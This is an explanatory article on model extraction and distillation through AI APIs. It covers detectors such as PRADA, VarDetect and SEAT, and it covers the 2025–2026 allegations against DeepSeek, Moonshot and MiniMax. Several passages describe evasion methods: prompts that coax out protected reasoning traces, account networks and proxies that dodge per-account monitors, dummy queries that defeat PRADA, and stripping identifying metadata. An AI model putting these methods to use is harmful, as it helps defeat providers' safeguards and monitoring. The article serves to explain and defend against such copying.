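# How AI developers detect unauthorised copying of their models through the API, and share intelligence about it

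## What copying a model through its API involves, and what the provider can see

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to their large language models through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a text, called the prompt, over the internet to the provider's servers, where the model runs and returns an answer. The customer never receives the model's parameters, the billions of numbers produced by training, but a customer who collects enough answers can use them to train a different model.

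Model extraction means building a full or partial copy of a model from its answers to queries. The usual method for language models is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but they object when a competitor distils them without permission. They cannot see a competitor's training runs, so they look for signs of distillation in the queries that reach their API.

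Developers give two main reasons for objecting to unauthorised copying. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), argues that a competitor can acquire capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. The Frontier Model Forum, in its *Issue Brief* (2026), adds that a copy can gain the original model's capabilities without its safety measures. The Forum is an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The safety argument is plausible, but it comes from companies that would also lose customers to a cheap copy.

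### How a student learns from a teacher

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) ran the whole procedure on a small scale, using 10,000 prompts: 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests such as summaries and explanations. The teacher, an open model called Qwen3-14B, answered each prompt once. Jiang then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three passes through the prompts and answers, and tested it on separate benchmarks.

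Fine-tuning here means continuing the training of a model that already works. The student reads the prompt and the opening of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the student's parameters so that the teacher's actual next token becomes more probable. Written out for a prompt x and a teacher's answer y₁, y₂, … , the procedure minimises

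−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, … , yₜ₋₁),

where p is the student's probability. A developer who distils in-house has more to work with, since the teacher's own probabilities and internal activations are available too. An outsider usually has only the text.

The text of a model's answers is enough to copy many of its capabilities. Jiang puts the cost of replicating a model's capabilities at tens of dollars for a few thousand queries, which is believable for a narrow skill and a student model that is already competent, but surely too low for matching a leading model across the board. It is also hard to make the text useless for training. When Jiang had another model reword every answer as freely as it could, the student scored 69.4% on a mathematics benchmark, against 67.8% with the original answers. Replacing 30% of the answers with deliberately wrong ones lowered the quality of the student's conversation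 but barely affected its mathematics and coding. The teacher and student came from the same family of models, and other pairings might behave differently. Still, results like these give providers a reason to want to know who is collecting the answers.

Besides collecting answers, copiers can have a strong model write tasks for reinforcement learning, and Anthropic describes operators who set out to generate tens of thousands of them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored well, so its developer needs many tasks and a way to score them. The student produces its own solutions to these tasks and may never see one of the teacher's.

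A developer can also give the stronger model the student's attempt and a marking scheme, ask for a score, and use the score to guide the student's training. The Frontier Model Forum says the operator can go further and ask the grader to explain its criteria, how it finds errors and how it weighs one fault against another. That explanation is also training data, because it contains the grader's reasoning.

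A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working through a problem, before its final answer. It is valuable because it gives the student a method to imitate as well as a result. Jiang tested this by removing the working from the teacher's answers, and the student's mathematics score fell from 67.8% to 31.4%. Its coding score did not fall, which Jiang explains by saying that a program already embodies the reasoning behind it. Jiang had switched off the teacher's separate "thinking" mode, so the working removed was text any customer could have read, rather than a hidden trace.

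OpenAI reported in November 2026 that student models did better at coding and defensive security work when they learned from exact reasoning traces than when they learned from high-level summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). Companies therefore often withhold the trace or show the customer only a summary. OpenAI calls the withheld text "protected reasoning" in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. People who want it anyway have to get the model to produce it, which they can try by asking for step-by-step reasoning alongside each answer or by giving the model a draft chain of reasoning to correct.

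### Three different aims

Some people who query a model this way want to reproduce the model itself, either by recovering its parameters or by building a function that returns the same output for every input. Others want to teach their own model a single skill, and do not care whether it resembles the original in other ways. A third group uses the model to grade the outputs of another model that they are training by other means. News coverage tends to call all three "distillation", but they produce different patterns in the API traffic.

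Someone trying to recover a model's parameters chooses queries for what they reveal about the underlying function, and these queries may not resemble a normal customer's. Google and OpenAI prohibit parameter recovery separately in their terms of service.

The Frontier Model Forum says the common targets of copying are mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding and tool use by agents, interpreting images and diagrams, and general problem-solving. To copy any of these skills, a person has to send the model realistic tasks, such as mathematics problems, broken programs or charts, which paying customers also send.

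A grading request has a long prompt containing another model's text, but the answer may be a single number. A detector that looks for long, step-by-step answers would miss these requests, while one that looks for odd inputs would miss the mathematics problems. Many legitimate developers also use a strong model to grade a weaker one's output, usually just to find out how good the weaker one is.

### When distillation is permitted

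Distillation is uncontroversial when a company applies it to its own models, typically to make a smaller version that costs less to run. It is also permitted when the teacher is an open model whose licence allows it, or a closed model whose owner has given permission. Distillation that the owner forbids is unauthorised, and companies and governments also call it "adversarial", "illicit" or "malicious".

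Contracts set out what a model's owner forbids. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". The same clause bans unapproved resale, any attempt to duplicate the service, and helping someone else do any of these things. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) use similar wording to prohibit developing models that compete with its services, and separately prohibit attempts to extract the underlying model, giving parameter weights as the example.

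The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses also bars customers from using output to develop competing models, with two exceptions. Customers may use output to train a model that mainly classifies or organises data, so long as they do not distribute it or sell it to others, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service. The agreement lists "model extraction" separately, as a form of reverse engineering. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply the ban on competing models to consumers and forbid them to extract output automatically.

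The line between permitted and prohibited use is less clear than these clauses make it look. Both Anthropic and OpenAI assign ownership of the outputs to the customer, so the restriction concerns what customers may do with text that they own. The meaning of "competing" is also open to argument. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train tools for summarisation, sentiment analysis or search, but rules out general-purpose chatbots. Yet the same page bans training any model without written permission, and lists using outputs "as training targets for models" among the prohibited practices. A summarisation tool that learns from Claude's summaries uses them as training targets, so a customer could read the page carefully and still not know whether the tool is allowed.

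Detection is difficult because the breach happens outside the API, when a customer trains a rival model on the answers. Two customers can send identical prompts and receive identical answers, and one then trains an in-house classifier while the other trains a rival chatbot. The provider sees the same traffic from both, so it has to infer how each will use the answers.

### What the provider can observe

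The provider receives much more than the prompt. The data Google says it collects from paying API customers includes account settings, billing history, the number of tokens in each prompt and response, authentication details, device identifiers and IP addresses (the network addresses from which requests arrive). Anthropic has used IP addresses and request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request) to connect traffic to particular companies. It has also treated shared payment methods and coordinated timing as signs that separate accounts were connected.

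Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have published warning signs that depend less on reading prompts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026) advises AI companies to compare each subscription with the amount of use it generates, and to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum use. A flat-fee subscription that generates as much use as a whole company would suggests that many people or machines are sharing it.

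Almost any of these signals can have an innocent cause:

| Signal | What might suggest copying | Who else might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer text | Thousands of variations on one template, or repeated demands for full reasoning | A business whose product sends the same template every time |
| Volume and timing | A new account at its limit from the first day, or accounts that start and stop together | A company moving an established product to a new provider |
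| Network address | Many accounts behind one address | A university or a large office |
| Payment | One card behind many accounts | An agency that pays for its clients' accounts |
| Device and client metadata | The same unusual software settings on supposedly unrelated accounts | Users of one popular software library |
| Links between accounts | Several of the above at once | Departments of a single firm |

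Some of this information can be missing or misleading. A proxy service resells access to the model by passing its customers' queries through its own accounts, so the provider sees the reseller's address and payment details instead of the customer's. Some resellers mix a copying operation's queries with those of unrelated users. The NSA, CISA and FBI also describe aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one connection and automatically strip out identifying details. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and answers after replying, so it may have no old text to compare.

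### One request, one account, a network of accounts

A detector can examine a single request, all of one account's activity over a period, or many accounts together. Anthropic has published an approximation of a prompt it saw in copying operations, which shows how much this choice matters. The prompt begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and then asks for insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning.

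Nothing in that prompt is suspicious. A retailer trying to understand last month's sales could have written it, and asking for transparent reasoning is sensible for anyone who plans to check the result. A person collecting reasoning traces would ask for the same thing. Jiang states as a premise, without testing any detector of queries, that a distillation query is indistinguishable from a legitimate one from the API's side. That seems right for a prompt like this one.

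Even a single request can be grounds for action, whoever sent it, if it tries to trick the model into writing out its protected reasoning. OpenAI therefore treats protecting individual requests and responses separately from investigating coordinated campaigns in *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

The provider can learn more by looking at the whole account. Suppose it finds the analyst prompt 400 times in a day, each time with a different table attached. It can then see that the work is automated, that every request is for the same kind of task, and perhaps that the tables cover an oddly wide range of industries for a single business. But a small company selling automated sales reports would produce much the same record. The operator can also open more accounts to form an account network, a set of accounts under one operator arranged so that no single account shows the full volume of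 queries. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, a number that many ordinary programmers must exceed.

The provider can see more by comparing accounts. Anthropic describes variations of the analyst prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. A retailer's traffic would not look like this. Similar prompts alone don't show coordination, because hundreds of strangers may send near-identical prompts after installing the same software. Shared payment details, or accounts that all change task within the same hour, would be much harder to explain by chance. The provider therefore has to group accounts before judging them, and a mistake in the grouping can link unrelated customers.

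A false positive is legitimate use that a detector flags as copying. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests, accounts or windows of traffic that the detector flags, so the figure means little without its unit. A false negative is copying that the detector misses.

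## The first detectors watched one account at a time, 2016 to 2022

Research on detecting copiers began with models much simpler than today's chatbots. By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, were offering machine learning as a service. A customer uploaded a table of data, the service trained a model on it, and an API answered queries about new cases. Many of these models were classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as good and bad credit risks. The services usually also returned a confidence value, the probability the model gave to each class.

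### Copying a model for seven cents

Those probabilities gave the models away, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, to stand in for a victim's, and then tried to copy them through the API. Each copy in this table agreed with its original on every input they tested:

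| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adults' incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | A survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so the copy of the digits model cost seven cents.

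The method for logistic regression is school algebra. With two classes, the model multiplies each feature of the input x by a weight, adds a constant β, and turns the total into a probability p. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β,

where w is the list of weights. The copier chose x and received p, so every answer is a linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with 112 features has 113 unknowns, and 113 queries are enough to solve for all of them. The inputs can be random.

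Tramèr and colleagues used a different method to copy decision trees. A tree sends each input through a series of simple tests, such as whether a loan is larger than a certain amount, to an endpoint with its own class and confidence value. The confidence value often identified the endpoint, so they could change one feature at a time and work out the tree's tests from where the value changed.

An obvious defence is to stop returning probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues found that copying still worked with class labels alone, but could take up to 100 times as many queries. For small neural networks, they needed 108,200 queries on average to reach 99.16% agreement between the copy and the original on test data, and they doubted that a copier would save money by making that many. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places did not affect their equation-solving attacks. Rounding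 to two or three weakened the attacks, but they still did far better than attacks using labels alone.

Tramèr and colleagues did not discuss monitoring queries as a countermeasure, but their results make a good case for it. A provider that reveals less in each answer forces the copier to send more queries, which leaves a longer record to examine. Some of the label-only attacks also searched for inputs on the border between two classes, where the model's answer flips, and an ordinary customer has little reason to send hundreds of these.

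The earliest monitors measured how clients' queries explored the space of possible inputs. Kesarwani and colleagues computed how much of that space the clients' combined queries had covered, and raised an alarm when coverage passed a set limit. Quiring and colleagues measured how close queries came to the borders between classes. Both groups worked with decision trees, which divide the input space into simple regions, and neither method extends to the more complex borders of a neural network. A legitimate customer with varied data may also trigger the coverage alarm.

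### PRADA tested the spacing of an account's queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed a detector intended to work for any type of model. It examined the distances between queries rather than the content of each one. They assumed that copiers had only a few real examples of the right kind of data and made the rest, typically by changing the pixels of a real image by a small, fixed amount. The altered images all lie at about the same distance from their originals, whereas the distances between ordinary photographs vary more.

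PRADA processes each query from an account as follows:

1. The provider's model classifies the query, say as a picture of a 7.
2. PRADA measures the distance from this query to the stored earlier queries in the same class and keeps the smallest. For images it uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels.
3. It adds that smallest distance to a running list for the account.
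4. If the distance is above a cutoff, PRADA also stores the query for later comparisons. The cutoff is the mean of the stored queries' own smallest distances minus one standard deviation, and it saves memory by leaving out near-duplicates.
5. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

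PRADA assumes that the distances between honest queries follow a bell curve. The better support for this is empirical. When Juuti and colleagues plotted the distances for ordinary images of digits and traffic signs, the curves came out close to normal, while the copying attacks produced spikes. They also cite a mathematical result that the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, is almost normally distributed. This justifies the assumption only loosely, because PRADA uses the distance to the nearest earlier query, not to a random one.

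The test in step 5 is the Shapiro–Wilk test, which computes

W = (Σᵢ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean, and the constants aᵢ reflect where the i-th smallest value would usually fall if the data were normal. W lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the sorted distances follow the pattern expected of normal data. PRADA raises an alarm when W drops below a threshold δ that the provider chooses.

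Two invented series of ten distances show the test at work. (PRADA itself would wait for more than 100.)

| | Distances, in order of arrival | W |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 8.3, 6.4, 10.1, 7.6, 8.9, 5.2, 9.4, 8.0, 11.0, 7.1 | 0.996 |
| Copier | 8.3, 7.4, 9.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.644 |

The customer's distances cluster around 8 and thin out evenly on both sides. The copier sends three real images and then seven slightly altered ones, each at a distance of about 2 from an image already sent. With δ set at 0.95, only the copier triggers an alarm.

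### What PRADA caught, and whom it would have accused

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. They ran four attacks: the line-search method of Tramèr and colleagues, which searches for the borders between classes; a method by Papernot and colleagues that slightly alters images; and two of their own, T-RND and COLOR. They simulated honest traffic from 30 customers, each sending 6,000 images drawn at random from a dataset. They split each customer's traffic into 120 chunks of 50 queries and counted each chunk with at least one alarm as a false positive.

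| Classifier and threshold | Chunks wrongly flagged | Line search | Image nudging | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not run |
| Traffic signs, δ = 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, δ = 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, δ = 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out one scenario | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The four columns on the right give the number of queries the copier had sent when PRADA detected the attack. Against the digit classifier, the image-nudging attack began with 100 real images, and PRADA caught it 20 queries after it switched to artificial images. The line-search attack went undetected for much longer because it opened with thousands of random inputs, whose distances look normal. This did not worry Juuti and colleagues, because that attack was also slow to produce a useful copy of a neural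 network.

These are strong results against the attacks of the time, but the zeros in the second column are somewhat suspect. Juuti and colleagues chose thresholds from the false-alarm curves of the same simulated customers, which partly guarantees a rate of zero. The rates are also measured per chunk, so if PRADA wrongly flags 0.6% of chunks, a customer who sends 120 chunks will set off about 0.7 false alarms on average, although a few customers would probably account for most of them.

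The last row leaves out the evaluation's most informative scenario, in which Juuti and colleagues imagined a self-driving car photographing a road sign repeatedly as it approached. They used 207 sequences of 30 pictures, each showing a single sign from a decreasing distance. Consecutive pictures were very similar until the jump to the next sign. The copier's row in the invented example could easily have come from such a car. At δ = 0.94, the setting PRADA needed to catch T-RND, these sequences caused many false alarms. Juuti and colleagues accepted that PRADA might not be reliable everywhere.

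A false alarm could also harm a legitimate customer. Juuti and colleagues suggested that a provider could either block a flagged account or send it the second or third most likely class, to spoil the copy without the copier noticing. In the second case, a car company flagged by mistake would receive wrong answers about road signs.

A copier who knew the algorithm could, for example, send dummy queries whose distances fill the gaps in the bell curve. The image-nudging attack on the digit classifier needed 14,274 dummies to hide 1,600 useful queries, and across all the attacks there were three to ten times as many dummies as original queries. These figures are lower bounds, because Juuti and colleagues calculated the distances the dummies would need but did not make the images. Simple ways of making them, such as adding random noise, did not fool PRADA. Still, at Amazon's 2016 price, all 15,874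 queries would have cost about $1.59.

Opening more accounts is easier, and Juuti and colleagues conceded that a copier with enough of them could get round PRADA. PRADA runs no test until an account has more than 100 distances on its list, so 16 accounts could send all 1,600 useful queries, 100 each, without any dummy queries.

### Real photographs and near-duplicates

PRADA was also weak because it relied on copiers manufacturing their images. By 2019 researchers had shown that a copier could instead download unrelated photographs from the web, send those, and train on the answers. PRADA was insensitive to this attack because real photographs have natural spacing even when they are unrelated to the model's job. *D-ADD* (2025) gives the example of a copier who sends pictures of clothing to a classifier of handwritten digits, which a person glancing at the queries would notice at once.

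Pal, Gupta and colleagues therefore went back to the content of the queries in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021). Their detector, VarDetect, uses a neural network to compress each image into a short list of numbers. They trained the network to put the provider's training images in one region and noisy versions of those images in another. VarDetect keeps the last 100 queries from each account and measures how far their distribution lies from that of the training images. If the gap exceeds a threshold, it alerts the provider's security team.

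In tests on three image classifiers, VarDetect separated honest users from copiers who sent random inputs, slightly altered images or unrelated photographs. It also tolerated honest users whose images belonged to classes it had never seen, such as unfamiliar traffic signs. Pal and colleagues designed it not to raise an alarm for a single strange query, since honest users occasionally send those and a security team would get too many alerts. The detector assumes that the provider knows roughly what honest queries look like, which is reasonable for a traffic-sign classifier.

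Like PRADA, *SEAT* (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) examines how queries relate to each other, but it replaces PRADA's measure of distance. Raw pixel distance is a poor guide to whether one image derives from another, because shifting a picture slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel. SEAT instead trains an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers, to give an image and an altered version of it similar lists. The training includes alterations chosen to be as hard as possible for the encoder to recognise, a method called adversarial training, which makes it harder for a copier to disguise one query as unrelated to another.

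SEAT compares an account's queries in this encoded form and counts the pairs that are suspiciously similar. When the count gets too high, the provider closes the account. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) says that extraction queries often differ from benign ones in the pattern of similarities among them. Dummy queries should help a copier less against SEAT than against PRADA, because they can correct the shape of a distribution but cannot remove similar pairs that SEAT has already counted. SEAT would presumably also have trouble with the approaching car.

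Zhang and colleagues also asked how many accounts a copier would need if the provider kept closing them. As an invented example, suppose a copy takes 50,000 queries and SEAT closes each account after 500, so the copier needs 100 accounts. If a new disguise lets each account survive for 2,000 queries, the copier needs only 25. The number of accounts needed is a more useful measure than a detection rate, because a detector that catches every account may still catch each one too late. How much of an obstacle that number presents depends on the price of an account. Needing 100 accounts is a serious obstacle if each requires a verified company, but a minor one if each requires only a new email address.

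### Why the methods do not carry over to language models

PRADA, VarDetect and SEAT made sense for image classifiers, but most of what they relied on has no clear equivalent in chatbot traffic. PRADA compares a query only with earlier ones in the same class, but a language model's answers do not fall into a fixed set of classes. VarDetect checks whether queries resemble the training data. A general-purpose language model has learned from text on almost every subject, so hardly any sensible prompt would look out of place.

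Distance is also harder to define for text. Two prompts can differ by one word and ask for opposite things, or share no words and ask for the same thing. Juuti and colleagues said PRADA could work on any data with a suitable measure of distance, and a modern text encoder supplies one. But closeness does not mean the same for prompts as for images. For example, a business that fills in one template over and over would quickly raise SEAT's count.

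Copiers of language models also have little need for strange inputs, because realistic tasks are plentiful. The copiers in PRADA's tests made synthetic images because they had few real ones.

The early evaluations also treated each account as wholly honest or wholly hostile. Simulated customers drew random images from a dataset, simulated copiers ran an attack script from start to finish, and no account did both. A real account might belong to a company where one team summarises contracts and another collects training data, or to a reseller with hundreds of unrelated customers. The old methods work much less well on such mixed traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) adapted PRADA and SEAT to batches of 1,500 text queries. SEAT flagged every batch made up entirely of attack queries, and PRADA flagged 77.8% of them. When only 5% of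 the queries came from an attack, the figures fell to 31.7% for SEAT and 18.9% for PRADA.

The first detectors also assumed that a copier uses one account. Pal and colleagues define each user as a single account "used by an individual". This was reasonable in 2016, when 650 queries were enough to copy a model and a copier didn't need a second account. Teaching a language model a broad skill takes far more queries, and Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, contrasts per-account monitors such as PRADA with a reported campaign that used about 24,000 accounts. Researchers had begun to drop the assumption by 2023, when *FDINet* looked for accounts whose queries deviated from normal in similar ways and treated the similarity as a sign that they were working together.

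## From suspicion to named companies, 2023 to February 2026

The first copies of chatbots were cheap, and their makers worked openly. In March 2023 a group at Stanford University spent less than $600 to make Alpaca, a small Meta model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers written by one of OpenAI's models. Other teams trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. They didn't use the API, so OpenAI had no unusual traffic to detect.

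Gudibande and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), trained a series of imitation models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that they closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training data covered heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy. Someone who wants a copy that can write code well therefore has to collect a lot of code, so their queries will be concentrated in a few subjects.

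Providers rarely enforced their terms in those years. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, recalls in the Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that academics and small developers worried about the terms in 2022 and 2023. He says the worry faded later in 2024, and that no provider had acted against a smaller developer.

Reasoning models then gave copiers something better to collect, their reasoning traces. As Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today*, developers use traces fairly early in training to teach a model to work through problems, then improve that ability with reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks the answers would be very hard to train on without the traces. OpenAI hid its reasoning models' traces by default. Google at first showed Gemini's but quickly hid them, which Lambert thinks was probably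 for fear of distillation.

### The suspicions about DeepSeek in 2025

In January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It rivalled American models that had apparently cost far more to train. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen large amounts of data leave through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024. Microsoft believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found evidence of distillation but, as Data Center Dynamics noted, provided no proof.

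David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said OpenAI had such evidence, according to *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025). Sacks gave no details either, and DeepSeek did not answer Bloomberg's questions, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI investigate whether DeepSeek illicitly obtained data from ChatGPT*. Many legitimate customers draw large amounts of text from an API, so the accusation depended on the link between the accounts and DeepSeek. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published its evidence for that link.

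OpenAI gave a US House committee more detail that spring. It alleged that DeepSeek employees had got round its safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. Mahmood (2026), who directs technology policy at the America First Policy Institute, endorses that conclusion in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* and adds that V3, the model on which R1 was built, often identified itself as ChatGPT.

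That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because by 2025 the web contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT. A model trained on the web could learn to call itself ChatGPT even if its developer had never queried OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3 would have taken in AI-generated text this way.

DeepSeek denied the copying in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on R1. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They said R1 had developed its own ways of reasoning through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a referee, could not be completely sure the denial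 was true, but thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method showed it was probably good enough without OpenAI's outputs.

The reproductions show that DeepSeek could have managed without copying, but not that it did. DeepSeek's denial covered only reasoning examples, while OpenAI had also alleged grading and filtering. DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper, and OpenAI had not published its account records, either of which might have settled the matter.

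### Google and OpenAI report on the same day

On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning traces. The operators told Gemini to write its "thinking content" in the main language of the user's input. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the operators wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, across a wide variety of tasks.

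An ordinary developer might give the same instruction to read the model's reasoning in Korean, but it is harder to think of an ordinary reason to attach it to 100,000 questions on all sorts of subjects. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the internal traces, but also, more cautiously, that they "lowered the risk" from it. It did not say how many accounts were involved or whether any of the prompts worked.

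Google named no company and no country. It attributed the extraction attempts it had seen to researchers and private companies "all over the world", and said that it had not seen the government-backed hacking groups it tracks attack its models directly. Later testimony to Congress nevertheless linked Google's findings to Chinese companies. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all detected campaigns by Chinese firms. Mahmood also told a House committee that Google had accused Chinese companies. A report from the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2026), more accurately says that Google had not explicitly identified anyone.

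In a memo the same day to the House committee on competition with China, OpenAI named DeepSeek and accused it of continuing to "free-ride" on American models, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). An internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers, intermediaries that pass requests on and so hide their origin. OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers. It tied most of the distillation it had seen to China and some to Russia.

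The memo alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models "for distillation in programmatic ways", according to a Reuters report carried by The News. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters. Mahmood quotes OpenAI as saying it had seen "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories behave in ways consistent with distillation. OpenAI said that operators had moved beyond collecting answers and were also using its models to filter data and to give feedback in place of humans.

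A DeepSeek employee's account is not suspicious in itself, because engineers everywhere use chatbots to fix their code. Hiding the source of the requests is more suspicious, though OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so anyone using them there has to hide it. The collection code is the strongest evidence of the three, if OpenAI described it correctly. OpenAI's own policy is also open to interpretation. In the memo, OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses and objected to "imitation frontier AI models", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI also described using a combination of machine learning and human review to prevent distillation, Semafor reported.

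### Anthropic names three companies

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic published the most detailed account of the three. It accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is presumably one prompt and its answer, though Anthropic did not define the term.

| Company | Exchanges | What the operators wanted from Claude | What stood out in the traffic | What tied it to the company |
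|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks, grading against a rubric, tactful rewrites of politically sensitive questions | Synchronised accounts, identical patterns, shared payment methods | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision, agents that operate a computer | Hundreds of accounts of varied types, and later attempts to reconstruct reasoning traces | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
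| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, and timing that fitted its public product roadmap |

DeepSeek's accounts behaved like servers sharing a workload. Anthropic thinks the operators spread requests evenly to get more answers per hour, to keep working if some accounts failed, and to avoid detection. Each account would then look only moderately busy, but the accounts would look alike and keep the same hours.

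Some of the DeepSeek prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind that answer and write it out step by step. This produces a new, plausible explanation that ends at the right answer, rather than Claude's hidden trace, but that may be enough to train a student model.

Other prompts asked for "censorship-safe" versions of questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic infers that DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. Any company offering a chatbot in China would be interested in doing that, so these prompts suggest what kind of customer sent them but not which one.

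Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, used different types of accounts that reached Claude by different routes, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. A detector that groups accounts by how they signed up would have separated them. The accounts were also heavily used, averaging at least 3,400 exchanges each if "hundreds" of accounts means fewer than a thousand. That is about five times the average for the three campaigns together.

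Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many paying customers also switch to a new model on the day it appears, but it is more suspicious when a large group of supposedly unrelated accounts switches together.

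Anthropic also said that all the campaigns sent an enormous volume of requests on a few subjects, used repetitive prompts such as the data-analyst template, and sought content useful for training. It has built several classifiers to find these patterns, including one for prompts meant to elicit step-by-step reasoning, and separate tools to detect coordination among accounts. It published no detection or false-positive rates for any of them.

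### How metadata points to a company

To name a company, Anthropic had to establish that the requests were connected, that their purpose was to train a model, and that a particular organisation was behind them. The prompts help establish the first two. To attribute the requests to an organisation, Anthropic relied on IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms.

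Anthropic did not say which metadata it used. As a hypothetical example, a coding tool might send the path of a user's project folder, such as `/home/lwang88/reward-model`, with each request. If a researcher at an AI company has the username lwang88 on a public code-sharing site, the provider has a lead. A single match could be a coincidence or an attempt to frame the company, but matches to ten researchers there, with prompts that fit their published research, would be strong evidence.

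This kind of evidence can still be useful when requests go through a proxy, because the reseller may pass their contents along unchanged. But a careful operator can remove the identifying details once a provider reveals that it reads them. Anthropic therefore had a good reason not to list the fields it used, but without that list nobody outside the company can check the matches.

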